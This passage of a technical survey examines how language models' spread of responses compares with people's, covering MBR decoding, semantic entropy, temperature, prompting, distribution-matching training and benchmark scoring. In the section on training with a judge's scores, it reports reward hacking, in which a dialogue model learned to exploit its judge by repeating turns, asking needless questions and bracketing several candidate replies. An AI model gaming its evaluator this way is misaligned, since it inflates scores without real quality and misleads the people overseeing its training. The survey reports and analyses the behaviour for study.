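The cut-off produced the largest gain, raising the MT-Bench score from 76.3 to 90.0 percent, a net gain of 11 of the benchmark's 80 prompts. Clustering gained three prompts and structure embeddings two. On AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts, the methods differed from standard MBR by about half a point or less. Standard MBR already won nearly every comparison there with a much older model, which left little room for improvement.

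The second turns of MT-Bench weaken the case for the cut-off. The last row averages both turns. If the first-turn results were the same as in the row above, the cut-off won only 50 percent of the second turns, compared with 66 percent for standard MBR and 70 percent for structure embeddings. Relative to standard MBR, the cut-off would then have lost slightly more on the second turns than it gained on the first.

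The result also depends heavily on the judge. With every method, the judge preferred a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o in at least 70 percent of comparisons, which is a reason to doubt that its preferences reflect quality alone.

If sensitivity to structure explains the gains, they should be largest for prompts where the responses vary most in structure. Eikema and colleagues sorted the prompts by how spread out the responses were in the fine-tuned embeddings, and found no clear trend in the gains. The embeddings may measure variety poorly on new kinds of prompt, or there may be too few prompts to show one. The methods may also help for a reason unrelated to structure. For example, a cut-off removes comparisons with incoherent samples as well as with samples that have a different act.

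### A judge as the utility function

Text similarity is a crude measure of usefulness. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) instead used a language model as the utility function. Their main judge, also a version of Prometheus, scored each candidate response to a prompt from 1 to 5, using another sample as the reference answer. They compared this method with several other selection rules on five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, drawing 30 candidates per prompt. GPT-4o evaluated the chosen responses.

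The table shows the average change from greedy decoding. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures the percentage of wins against GPT-4, adjusted for length, and MT-Bench here uses scores from 1 to 10.

| Rule | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| MBR with Prometheus | +3.62 | +0.28 |
| Best score from Prometheus without a reference | +1.74 | +0.13 |
| MBR with BERTScore | +1.50 | +0.08 |
| MBR with ROUGE (word overlap) | +1.33 | +0.11 |
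| MBR with embedding similarity | −1.42 | +0.03 |
| Beam search | −0.50 | −0.09 |

The judge did better when it compared a candidate with other samples than when it scored the candidate alone, and Wu and colleagues found the same advantage with every judge they tried. They suggest that judges are less accurate without a reference, and that averaging over 30 comparisons reduces the effect of their mistakes.

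A judge could make the choice less sensitive to the mix. Similarity scores usually penalise a question when the reference is an inform, but a judge can recognise that both are good replies. If it gave a good question nearly the same score whichever reply served as the reference, the weights in the sum over structures would hardly matter. Scoring each candidate on its own removes the weights completely. The mix then matters only because a system can't choose a kind of reply it hasn't sampled. The over-concentrated model from the lab-retreat example produces a commissive 2 percent of the time, so 55 percent of its sets of 30 samples would contain none. At the human share of 10 percent, only 4 percent of sets would contain none.

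Wu and colleagues did not test whether their judge treats structures this evenly. Their main experiments also narrowed the mix by sampling at a temperature of 0.3. If the act depended only on the first token, this temperature would raise a 55 percent share of informs to 66 percent, which would change the choice in the two-act example from the compromise to an inform. In a separate test with Llama 2 70B, win rates increased as the temperature rose towards 1.0 and fell sharply above it. The candidates became more varied up to that point, then too poor to be useful.

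The judge also takes a lot of compute, because comparing every pair of 30 candidates in both directions requires 870 judgements per prompt. To avoid this computation, Wu and colleagues trained models on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates. After three rounds, a 13-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding won 15.3 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, up from 8.2 percent before training and above the 13.6 percent the untrained model achieved with MBR. Such training may also reinforce a wrong mix. If MBR keeps favouring the most common act, each round will make that act more common, and the win rate wouldn't show this.

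Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, point out that many utility functions give a different score if the candidate and the reference swap places. For example, a reply that informs and then asks a question contains most of what is in replies that do only one of these, so it does well on a score that only measures how much of the reference it covers. It does worse on a score that also penalises extra material. Whether MBR favours compromises therefore depends partly on the utility function. In their translation experiments, the effect of changing the weight on each direction of comparison varied between utility functions but was fairly similar across languages and datasets.

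### Which errors change the choice?

The effect of a wrong mix depends on what the system has to return. In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) work out the best choice for several kinds of output. They convert each sampled response into a simpler form, such as a label or a set of items, then combine the samples in that form. The result doesn't have to match any of the samples.

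| Output | Best choice | Errors in the mix that change it |
|---|---|---|
| One label, where every mistake is equally bad | The most common label | A different label takes the lead |
| A set of items, where every missing or extra item counts equally | All items that appear in at least half of the samples | An item's share crosses 50 percent |
| A set of probabilities, judged by KL divergence | The average of the sampled probabilities | Any error that changes the average |

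The second row suits replies that contain several acts, as most emotionally supportive replies do. Suppose people would validate the other person's feelings in 60 percent of replies and ask a question in 55 percent, while a model validates in 95 percent and asks in 10 percent. The rule would include validation under either set of rates, so the model's exaggeration of it does no harm. But under the model's rates, the rule would leave out the question, which most people would have asked.

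Such a rule can also leave out everything. In an example from Tomov and colleagues, three responses to a question about which oceans border the United States each name a different ocean. No ocean appears in half of the responses, so the best set is empty. The same rule could produce an empty reply in a conversation where people respond in many different ways.

On questions with several correct answers, combining samples from one model, Gemma 3 12B, left an average of 0.60 missing or extra items, compared with 0.67 when choosing the best single sample. The gains over other decoding rules were largest when the samples varied most. Eikema and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it, although the tasks were very different.

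When only one dialogue act is chosen, the size of the mismatch poorly predicts its effect. In the earlier example, the total variation distance between the model and people was 0.35 for both the bank question and the job news, and the model's most common act was inform both times. Inform was also people's most common act after the bank question. After the job news, however, half of the people asked a question and only a tenth informed, so choosing the model's most common act would be wrong.

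A much smaller error can change the choice if two acts are nearly tied. In the lab-retreat example, people informed 45 percent of the time and asked a question 30 percent of the time. A model that informed 36 percent of the time and asked a question 39 percent of the time would be only 0.09 away from people, but it would choose to ask a question. The over-concentrated model, at a distance of 0.40, would choose to inform, as people most often did.

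Identifying the most common act takes fewer human replies than measuring the whole mix, at least when its lead is clear. For the bank question, where 80 percent of people inform, informs would be the majority in 94 percent of samples of five replies. Existing datasets with five replies per context could therefore reveal some wrong choices, even though they are too small to measure calibration. Smaller leads require more replies to detect. With the lab-retreat shares, informs would outnumber questions in only about 88 percent of samples, even with 50 replies in each.

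## What does it do to repeated sampling, and can the spread be restored?

Drawing many samples makes it less likely that a kind of response will be missing, but doesn't correct how common each kind is. An over-concentrated model needs many samples to produce its rare kinds of response, and agreement among those samples is weaker evidence that the shared answer is right. Developers can make a model's output more varied by changing the prompt or the temperature. Matching the human mix is harder, because someone has to know that mix or train the model to predict it.

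### How many samples does a rare act need?

If a kind of response has probability q, one sample misses it with probability 1 − q. The chance of seeing it at least once in n independent samples is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table applies this to the lab-retreat conversation. The columns for people assume that each reply comes from a different person.

| Dialogue act | Seen in ten samples, people | Seen in ten samples, model | Samples for a 90% chance, people | Samples for a 90% chance, model |
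|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | 99.7% | >99.9% | 4 | 2 |
| Question | 97% | 57% | 7 | 28 |
| Directive | 80% | 40% | 15 | 45 |
| Commissive | 65% | 18% | 22 | 114 |

If a type of response makes up a small share q of outputs, a 90 percent chance of seeing it at least once requires about 2.3/q samples. Commissives, such as promises, are one-fifth as common in the model's responses as in people's, so finding one with the same probability requires about five times as many samples from the model.

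The formula applies to one context at a time, so using a share pooled across contexts can overestimate the chance of sampling a given type of reply. Suppose commissives make up 2 percent of a model's replies overall, but all of them occur in a tenth of contexts, where they make up 20 percent of replies. Ten samples per context would then include a commissive in only 9 percent of contexts, and no number of samples could raise this above 10 percent.

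### Options, candidates and training data

Suppose a messaging app suggests three replies to the remark about the retreat, each sampled from the over-concentrated model. All three would perform the same act 61 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent if they were sampled from the human mix. The app could avoid this repetition without a calibrated model by requesting one reply of each act, as Eikema and colleagues did when they built their test sets.

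Best-of-n selection draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If the best reply to the retreat remark is an offer to make the arrangements, which is a commissive, ten samples include any commissive only 18 percent of the time. *PRISM* (2026) describes the same problem in reasoning tasks, where repeated samples follow the same paths and seldom reach rarer but stronger answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) makes a similar point about mathematical proofs. A narrow mix of reply types does less harm if the best informing reply is nearly as good as the best offer.

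Best-of-n selection can also give a system a very different mix of replies from the model underneath it. If the scorer always preferred commissives, best-of-ten would return them 18 percent of the time, although they make up only 2 percent of the model's replies.

For synthetic data, the share of each act matters as well as its presence. Ten thousand replies from the over-concentrated model would include about 200 commissives, which may be plenty of examples, but a model trained on all the replies would learn to produce commissives rarely. A developer who knew the human mix could discard replies until the shares matched it. This would leave 2,000 of the 10,000, including all 200 commissives but only 900 of the 8,500 informs. Weighting the replies instead would keep them all, but an average estimated from them would be only about as precise as one from 4,300 replies drawn from the human mix.

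Reinforcement learning also depends on varied samples, because it can only reward what the model produces. According to *PRISM*, once the samples become variants of one solution, comparing them provides little feedback and the model stops improving.

### Disagreement as a sign of error

Developers also use repeated samples to estimate whether a model is likely to be wrong. One common measure, semantic entropy, groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups' shares. If ten answers to a question about a capital city name six different cities among them, the entropy is high and the system might decline to answer.

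Treating high entropy across sampled answers as a sign of uncertainty works when only one meaning can be correct. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) gives the counterexample "What is a date?", where "date" could mean a calendar day, a fruit or a romantic meeting. A model that gives a different good answer each time gets maximum entropy, while one that mostly repeats the same nonsense gets low entropy and looks confident.

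In the lab-retreat example, a model that matched people would have more than twice as much entropy over acts as the over-concentrated model. A system that rejected high-entropy answers might therefore reject the better-calibrated model's replies, even if they were all suitable.

Ilia and Aziz propose a confidence measure called ProbAR, the share of sampled responses that are adequate, even if those responses differ in meaning. They estimate it by drawing ten samples and having a language model judge each one separately. They tested it with OPT models of 2.7 to 30 billion parameters on two sets of questions and on next-word prediction. They scored each measure by AUROC, which is how often it gives a correct prediction more confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance.

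ProbAR outperformed semantic entropy in nearly every comparison on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. On 50 hand-labelled ambiguous questions, it did better even when people had grouped the answers for semantic entropy, so poor grouping doesn't explain the difference. The experiments used old OPT models and short responses, but the argument doesn't depend on either.

ProbAR doesn't measure whether a model's mix of replies matches people's. If every reply to the retreat remark were adequate, the over-concentrated model and one that matched people would both score 1.

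The opposite mistake occurs when a model repeats a wrong answer. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers to each of 790 questions about common misconceptions and grouped answers that shared many pairs of letters. For 40 percent of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. The entropy across groups is then zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC on these questions is necessarily 0.5, equal to chance. The average entropy of the next-token probabilities in a single answer did only slightly better on the same questions, with an AUROC of 0.603.

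The 40 percent figure depends heavily on the set-up:

- **Length.** The main test cut answers off at 40 tokens. On 50 questions, the share with one group fell from 32 percent at that length to 8 percent at 200 tokens. The abstract gives 33.5 percent at 200 tokens for a larger set of 200 questions, so the effect on longer answers is uncertain.
- **Model.** On the same 200 questions, the share was 28.5 percent for the post-trained Qwen3 14B, 5.5 percent for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.5 percent for Tulu 3. For the Qwen3 base model it was 1 percent.
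- **Grouping.** Grouping by embeddings raised the share from 40 to 79 percent. Models that test whether two answers imply each other put it at only 6 to 9 percent on the 200 questions for which letter pairs gave 28.5 percent.

Agreement isn't always a fault. All ten answers about swallowing watermelon seeds correctly said that the seeds pass through harmlessly. Even where the answers fell into several groups, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.572, so narrow sampling only partly explains its poor performance on these questions.

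### Rewarding agreement only when it is right

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, train models so that agreement among samples becomes a better sign of correctness. An ordinary correctness reward gives every wrong answer zero, so repeating one wrong answer scores no worse than giving different wrong answers. Their method adds a second reward, which for a correct answer is the share of the other samples that agree with it and for a wrong answer is the share that disagree.

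Suppose five of eight samples give the correct answer, two give the same wrong answer and one gives another wrong answer. If both rewards have equal weight, each correct answer earns 1 + 3/7, or about 1.43. The two matching wrong answers earn 6/7 each, and the remaining wrong answer earns 1. Without the correctness reward, the wrong answers would earn more than the correct ones. When the researchers removed it, accuracy on one set of questions fell to about 3 percent.

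The researchers measured confidence as exp(−entropy), which is one divided by the effective number of answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, training cut the average calibration error over four sets of questions from 0.173 to 0.108 and raised the average AUROC from 0.747 to 0.834. Accuracy on the training task was 27 percent, compared with 31 percent when they rewarded only correctness.

All four datasets consist of questions with short answers. In open conversation, the same reward could remove legitimate variety. If every reply to the retreat remark counted as correct, and two replies counted as agreeing when they performed the same act, the human mix of replies would receive an average agreement reward of Σp² = 0.325, while a model that always informed would receive 1. Yu and colleagues' analysis shows that when nearly all the samples are correct, the agreement reward favours giving a single answer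 every time.

### Temperature

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to increase variety, but it changes the probabilities of tokens, not of dialogue acts. If the act depends only on the first token, a temperature of 3 would change the over-concentrated model's mix to 0.47, 0.21, 0.18 and 0.13, in the order of the table above, and reduce its distance from people from 0.40 to 0.09. But the same temperature would apply to every later token, which would probably make the replies incoherent.

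If the act depends on more than the first token, a higher temperature can even narrow the mix of acts. In the earlier example, with sixty wordings of an inform and ten of a question, a temperature of 2 would raise the share of informs from 60 to 75 percent if each wording were a single token, because a higher temperature favours the act with more wordings.

Temperature also can't change the order of the options' probabilities. After the invented job news, the model favours the wrong act. Even an infinite temperature, which makes all four acts equally likely, would only reduce the distance from 0.35 to 0.25.

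Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, measured how much adjusting the temperature helps a model match the spread of human answers to multiple-choice opinion survey questions. The average Wasserstein distance between Llama 3.2 1B's answer distribution and the human one was 0.22. The best single temperature reduced it to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but this required knowing the human answers.

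### Rewording the prompt

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), who reanalysed the time metaphors, also tested whether a different prompt would produce more variety. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* compared the plain request for a metaphor with five rewordings, using 12 topics and 15 models, with 50 responses for each combination. One rewording told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Another told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something different.

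All five rewordings increased the spread of the embeddings, as measured by effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. With the poet prompt, the effective rank rose from 17.4 to 28.9 within a single model and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all the models. Longer answers don't explain the increase, because the prompt with the largest gain produced the shortest responses.

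The number of ideas changed much less. When a language model sorted the responses by their main idea, the effective number of ideas was 3.34 for the plain prompt, 3.99 for the poet prompt and 3.97 for the prompt to avoid the usual metaphor. Neither increase was statistically significant, but with only 12 topics the test could easily have missed a modest increase.

With these two prompts, the most common idea's share of the responses that the labeller could classify fell from 48 percent to 34 or 35 percent. However, the share of responses it couldn't classify rose from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent. Some of those responses may contain new ideas and others may be obscure. The study didn't measure quality.

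### Asking for several responses with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues proposed Verbalized Sampling along with their account of raters' preference for typical text. The method prompts a model to write several responses with a probability for each, and software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of five coffee jokes, one of which might have a probability of 0.35 and another 0.25. The method needs no training, and the model writes each response with the earlier ones in its context. According to Liu, it recovered 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity.

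The probabilities may contribute little to this. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a prompt that simply asked for all the answers at once. The table shows the percentage of possible answers that the model gave with each prompt on a set of simple questions, when it could give up to 50.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for all answers | 88.6% | 89.8% |
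| Ask for all answers with probabilities | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| Original Verbalized Sampling prompt | 79.2% | 68.6% |

This comparison measures how many different answers a prompt produces, but calibration depends on whether their probabilities are right. Arabi and colleagues tested this by describing a probability distribution to Qwen2.5 1.5B and asking for draws from it. The probabilities the model wrote next to its draws had a median total variation distance of 0.71 from the target. A larger model might do better, but a list of varied replies with probabilities attached isn't necessarily calibrated.

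### Training on target distributions

Training can change the mix of answers itself. For *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90 tasks in which answers vary, such as survey responses, poems and random draws. Each training example describes a task and then lists many answers in random order, and the model learns to predict only the answers. As with base models, the log score rewards it for matching how often each kind of answer occurs, but here the researchers chose the data for its variety.

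They applied the method to base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and tested them on tasks from other sources. The table shows averages across the three families. The middle column shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target on seven datasets, most of which consist of human responses. The last column shows the number of different valid answers among 100 samples on 22 other tasks.

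| Version | Divergence from target | Different valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.083 | 5.8 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.228 | 11.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 | 36.7 |

The base models produced few valid answers partly because they often didn't follow the description. Their divergence was already low, and Spectrum Tuning improved on it in only 10 of 21 comparisons, with 10 ties. Its larger advantage was that it kept a spread like the base model's while producing answers that fit the task. Spectrum Tuning also produced the most valid answers when each model used its own best temperature.

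Training that started from the instruction-tuned models also gave a divergence of 0.069, so training can restore a spread that post-training has narrowed, at least for short answers. On open-ended chat prompts, though, the models trained this way often ignored requirements such as "In five words". On standard tests, they did about as well as base models and worse than instruction-tuned ones.

Arabi and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning. An obvious reward would score a whole group of samples by how closely it matches the target. But GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward, so if every sample has the same reward, nothing is left to learn from. They therefore give sample i, with outcome xᵢ, its own reward:

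Aᵢ = 2 (target share of xᵢ − share of xᵢ among the other samples)

Suppose 64 replies to the retreat remark include 55 informs and one commissive, and the target is the human mix. Each inform gets a reward of 2(0.45 − 54/63), or about −0.81, and the commissive gets 2(0.10 − 0), or 0.20. Training then makes informs rarer and commissives more common until their shares match the human mix.

They tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with mathematical distributions, such as the number of boxes left empty when items are placed in them at random. The table shows results for 100 target distributions of types the model hadn't trained on. Excess distance is the total variation distance from the target, minus the distance a perfect sampler would show by chance.

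| Method | Excess distance | Knowledge test (MMLU) | Instruction test (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Training with the reward | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The reward gave the lowest error without harming the model's other abilities, but it still left most of the error on these new types of target. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained on survey opinions and draws from an urn, which removed 80 to 92 percent of the excess distance on new prompts of the same kinds. When the prompt didn't state the probabilities and the model had to infer them from the context, training still removed 56 to 69 percent. This second result is more relevant to conversation, where nobody tells the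 model what share of people would ask a question.

Both studies tested how well models match the human spread mostly on short answers from a fixed set of options. To apply the reward to dialogue acts, a developer would need a classifier for the acts and, as a target, the mix of acts humans use in each training context. Any classifier errors would carry over into that target.

Jo's experiments show that training on a distribution can have side effects on other tasks. Fine-tuning on survey questions reduced the average distance on new questions to 0.13, much lower than a single temperature achieved, but made the model worse on most topics of a knowledge test. Fine-tuning on answers from the game show *Family Feud* improved the knowledge scores but harmed creative writing. The model cut off about a third of its stories and often stopped its jokes before the punchline. Jo suggests that it had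 learned to end early from the very short answers in the training data. The model had one billion parameters, and larger models may be less affected.

### Does the model have to change?

Jiang and colleagues studied repetitive answers and concluded that the solution has to come from training, mainly because min-p sampling left most of the repetition in place. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about others, and that human ratings collected by min-p's own developers show no gain in diversity. They add that Jiang and colleagues didn't test any change to training, and that a company can reword prompts automatically, without users having to do anything.

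These objections are sound, and the rewording experiment shows that a prompt can increase at least some kinds of variety. Arabi and colleagues agree more with Jiang and colleagues, but they set a harder goal, which is for a model to match a particular distribution. The best method that left the model unchanged removed only 19 percent of the error. The results are compatible, since a prompt can make responses more varied without bringing them closer to the target distribution.

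Some methods fall between prompting and training. Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, increase the size of the model weights that are active for prompts such as "Surprise me" but not for "Be precise", without further training. Human raters judged the modified model's suggested uses for everyday objects to be more original and surprising, but less useful.

Software can also choose the act, by drawing one at random from the human mix and telling the model to write a reply of that kind. In the lab-retreat example, if the model followed the instruction 90 percent of the time and informed the rest of the time, its distance from people would be only 0.055. This requires no training, but someone has to supply the human mix for each context. For new conversations, a model would have to predict the mix, and training on human responses seems hardest to avoid for that step.

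### More variety or the right mix?

Most of these remedies aim for more variety, which isn't the same as calibration. A model that used all four acts equally would have the largest possible effective number, 4, but its distance from people would still be 0.25 in the lab-retreat example and 0.55 for the question about the bank's opening hours. A model that always informed would be only 0.20 from people on the bank question, so an even spread would be much worse there than no spread.

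Some training methods assume that all outcomes should be equally common. Arabi and colleagues point out that an earlier method, GAPO, does this by penalising each response according to how many others in the group share its outcome. Prompts that tell a model to avoid the usual answer have a similar problem. If most people would compare time to a river, a model that avoids that comparison gives answers less like theirs.

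An even spread can still be useful for offering options or searching for the best candidate. If four acts were equally likely, eight samples would include any given act about 90 percent of the time. Commissives take 22 samples to reach that rate, even from the human mix. An even spread would be wrong for data meant to represent people, because responses that are rare among people should also be rare in the data.

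## What do single references and judges miss about the spread of responses?

Benchmarks usually score one response at a time. Some compare it with a human response, called the reference, and others have a person or a language model rate it. Neither score shows the spread of a model's responses, and comparison with references can favour a model whose responses vary too little over one that matches the human spread. High ratings are still good evidence of the quality of individual responses, which may matter more than the spread for an assistant.

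### One human reply

Suppose a benchmark contains one human reply to the remark about the lab retreat, drawn at random from the human mix. A model gets a point if its own reply performs the same dialogue act. With p for the human shares and q for the model's, the expected score is Σpq. For the over-concentrated model, that is

0.45 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.08 + 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.416

The over-concentrated model therefore beats one with the human mix, and always informing gives the highest score any model can expect.

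| Model | Matches one human reply | Matches at least one of five | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mix | 0.325 | 0.80 | −1.24 |
| Over-concentrated | 0.416 | 0.91 | −1.67 |
| Always informs | 0.450 | 0.95 | −∞ |

The log score ranks the three models in the opposite order. It needs only one human reply per context, so a single reference isn't the problem in itself. The matching score goes wrong because it depends only on the reply the model produced, not on the probability the model gave to the human reply.

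Benchmarks more often compare words or meanings than dialogue acts, but the same problem arises. A model scores best by always producing the reply that is most similar, on average, to what people say. MBR decoding looks for such a reply, so it can raise a reference-based score while removing nearly all variety.

### More than one human reply

A common remedy is to collect more references. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) points out that one or a few references can't cover the possible outputs of an open-ended task, and *One Reference or Many?* (2026) cites earlier work that recommends using several for dialogue. Extra references make the score fairer to less common replies. A question about the retreat matches a single human reply 30 percent of the time and at least one of five replies 83 percent of the time.

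The ranking of the three models stays the same, though. Any benchmark that scores each response separately and averages the scores gives a model Σqv, where q is the share of the model's responses of each kind and v is that kind's average score. Adding references changes the values of v, but a model can always maximise the sum by producing only the kind with the highest v.

The remedy, as with the distances between replies, is to compare the model's replies with each other as well. Suppose a researcher draws two replies from the model in each context, doubles the rate at which they match the human reply, and subtracts the rate at which they match each other. The expected result is

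2Σpq − Σq² = Σp² − Σ(p − q)²

The term Σp² is the same for every model, so the score is highest when the model's mix matches the human mix. The score is 0.325 for a model with the human mix, 0.100 for the over-concentrated model and −0.100 for the model that always informs. This score can rank models correctly with only one human reply per context if it is averaged over many contexts.

With a second human reply in each context, we can also estimate Σp², the probability that two human replies match, and therefore how far even the best model is from people. Measuring the distribution of replies in any single context still takes dozens of human replies.

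People can also rate several responses together. *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs* (2025) had five people count how many replies in each set of five were distinct in meaning, distinct in wording and coherent. These counts would show when a model repeats itself. But the highest count isn't always closest to what people would produce, because some contexts, such as an apology, invite little variety.

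### Training on a judge's scores

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) tested the effect of training a model on comparisons with single human replies. They cut off DailyDialog conversations at each turn and trained Qwen2.5 3B in four ways to produce the next turn, using 76,052 training examples.

Two versions learned from a judge, another copy of Qwen2.5 3B. The judge gave each reply two scores from 0 to 1, one for how similar its meaning was to the real reply's and one for how much of the real reply's information it contained. The other two versions learned to give the real reply a high probability. Only one version in each pair wrote out its reasoning before replying.

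Training for likelihood is harder with reasoning, because many different lines of reasoning z could precede the same reply y. The exact objective is the logarithm of the reply's average probability over all of them. Gandhi and colleagues instead maximised the average of the logarithm, which can never be higher:

log E[P(y|x,z)] ≥ E[log P(y|x,z)]

This rewards reasoning that makes the real reply more predictable and also trains the model to predict the reply from that reasoning.

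Two people then compared 100 replies from each version with the real replies, without knowing which was which, and either chose the more appropriate one or declared a tie. A version as good as the real replies would score about 50 percent.

| Training | Reasoning | Log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Likelihood | No | −1.72 | 47.25% |
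| Likelihood | Yes | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge's scores | No | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's scores | Yes | −10.2 | 0% |

The judge's combined score rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. But both judge-trained versions gave real replies a lower probability than the untrained model did, and neither won any comparisons. Their replies were long and over-accommodating, with needless affirmations and tangents.

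Gandhi and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. It repeated recent turns word for word, asked unnecessary questions, and put several possible replies in brackets, which could raise its score because one of them might match the unknown reference. These tricks worked less well on a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, but it was too expensive to use for training.

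Even a perfect judge could have left the model with too narrow a spread of responses. Suppose the judge gave 1 to a reply with the same act as the real one and 0 to any other. For the retreat remark, an inform would earn 0.45 on average and a question 0.30. The paper gives the strength of the KL penalty, β, as 0.001 in one place and 0.01 in another. Even at 0.01, fully optimising the reward would multiply the odds of an inform over a question by exp(0.15/0.01), or about 3.3 million. The model would then give almost no probability to questions people really ask, even without reward hacking.

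The experiment can't separate these two causes because nobody counted the dialogue acts. The win rates of zero do suggest hacking, since a model that only gave information too often should still win some comparisons.

The likelihood-trained model was trained and tested on DailyDialog, so much of its improvement may come from learning that dataset's short, textbook style. The win rates of the two likelihood versions are too close to tell apart with 100 replies each. A win rate near 50 percent also doesn't show that a model varies its replies as people do, because one suitable reply per conversation would be enough to reach it.

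*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) reports, by contrast, that reinforcement learning on the likelihood of real replies produced less human-like text than learning from similarity scores or from a reward modelled on the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell people from machines. However, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored how human-like the text was. The researchers also recruited 360 people to tell real replies from generated ones, but left the likelihood version out of that test because Claude had scored it poorly.

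### Do judges recognise equally good responses?

If people like two responses equally but a reward model consistently scores one higher, training will shift probability towards that one. Jiang and colleagues studied this as part of their work on repetitive answers. They chose 50 open-ended requests and 15 responses to each, picked from different clusters for variety. For each of the 750 responses, 25 people gave a rating from 1 to 5. Another 25 people compared the two responses in each of 500 pairs.

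The researchers compared these ratings with three kinds of automatic score: the probability each of 56 language models assigned to the response, scores from six reward models, and ratings from two judges, GPT-4o and Prometheus, with two sets of criteria each. The table shows average correlations with the mean human rating. The middle columns cover the 40 percent of responses with the most similar human ratings, chosen in two ways. The last column covers the 120 responses people disagreed about most, as measured by the entropy of the ratings.

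| Automatic score | All responses | Similar quality, across all requests | Similar quality, within each request | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model probability | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Reward models | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Judges | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that automatic scores agree less well with people when responses are of similar quality. But some of this drop in agreement is a statistical effect, because a correlation falls whenever the range of scores shrinks. In one test, they removed the responses with unusually high or low human ratings, about a fifth of the total, and GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.28. If the ratings were normally distributed, removing the top and bottom tenths would lower the correlation to about 0.30 without any change in how well GPT-4o judged each response.

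Correlation is also the wrong measure for this question. If people liked several responses equally, the responses' average ratings would differ only by chance, and even a perfect judge's scores wouldn't correlate with those differences. The smaller drop within requests doesn't show that the judges gave equally good responses similar scores either, because people may have rated answers to some requests higher than answers to others. A better test would measure how much a judge's scores vary among responses that people like equally.

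The effect of disagreement is uncertain too. For reward models and judges, the correlations in the last column are close to those for all responses. They fall to about zero for the 30 most divisive responses, but samples that small give unreliable correlations. With a measure of disagreement that corrects for chance, the judges' correlation for the top 30 was 0.32, slightly above their average for all responses.

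The stronger evidence against automatic scores is their low agreement with people overall. In the paired comparisons, two reward models correlated with human preferences at 0.40 and only 0.05, although both were among the top-ranked models on a standard benchmark. The study doesn't appear to include a human control, such as the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of the other 24, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from differences in taste between people.

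### Behaviours that helpfulness ratings don't reveal

Human ratings can also hide differences between kinds of response. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied three behaviours in emotional support. Suppose someone writes that a friend ignored a message out of spite. A reply might soothe by calling the hurt understandable, reframe by suggesting the friend was busy, or endorse by agreeing that it was spite.

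GPT-5.6 Luna answered 2,991 Reddit posts three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models labelled the replies. In a separate study, 94 people without clinical training each rated the three replies to one of 30 posts. The first three columns show the change from the replies with no special instruction, in standard deviations, and the last shows average helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4.

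| Role | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 2.73 |
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 | 2.87 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 | 2.78 |

The friend endorsed more than the therapist and reframed less, but lay raters found them about equally helpful. Chi and colleagues also asked these raters to look for each behaviour, and compared their majority votes with the labels of two clinically trained annotators. Both annotators marked 30 instances of endorsement, and the lay raters found 18 of them. When both annotators marked endorsement as absent, the lay raters agreed 86 percent of the time.

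The sample is small, and a 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 42 to 75 percent. The lay raters didn't do much better on reframing, finding 67 percent of instances. The trained annotators also had trouble with endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40. The language models agreed better with the annotators' average score, with kappas of 0.63 and 0.65, so a judge that looks for a specific behaviour may be useful even if its overall ratings are not.

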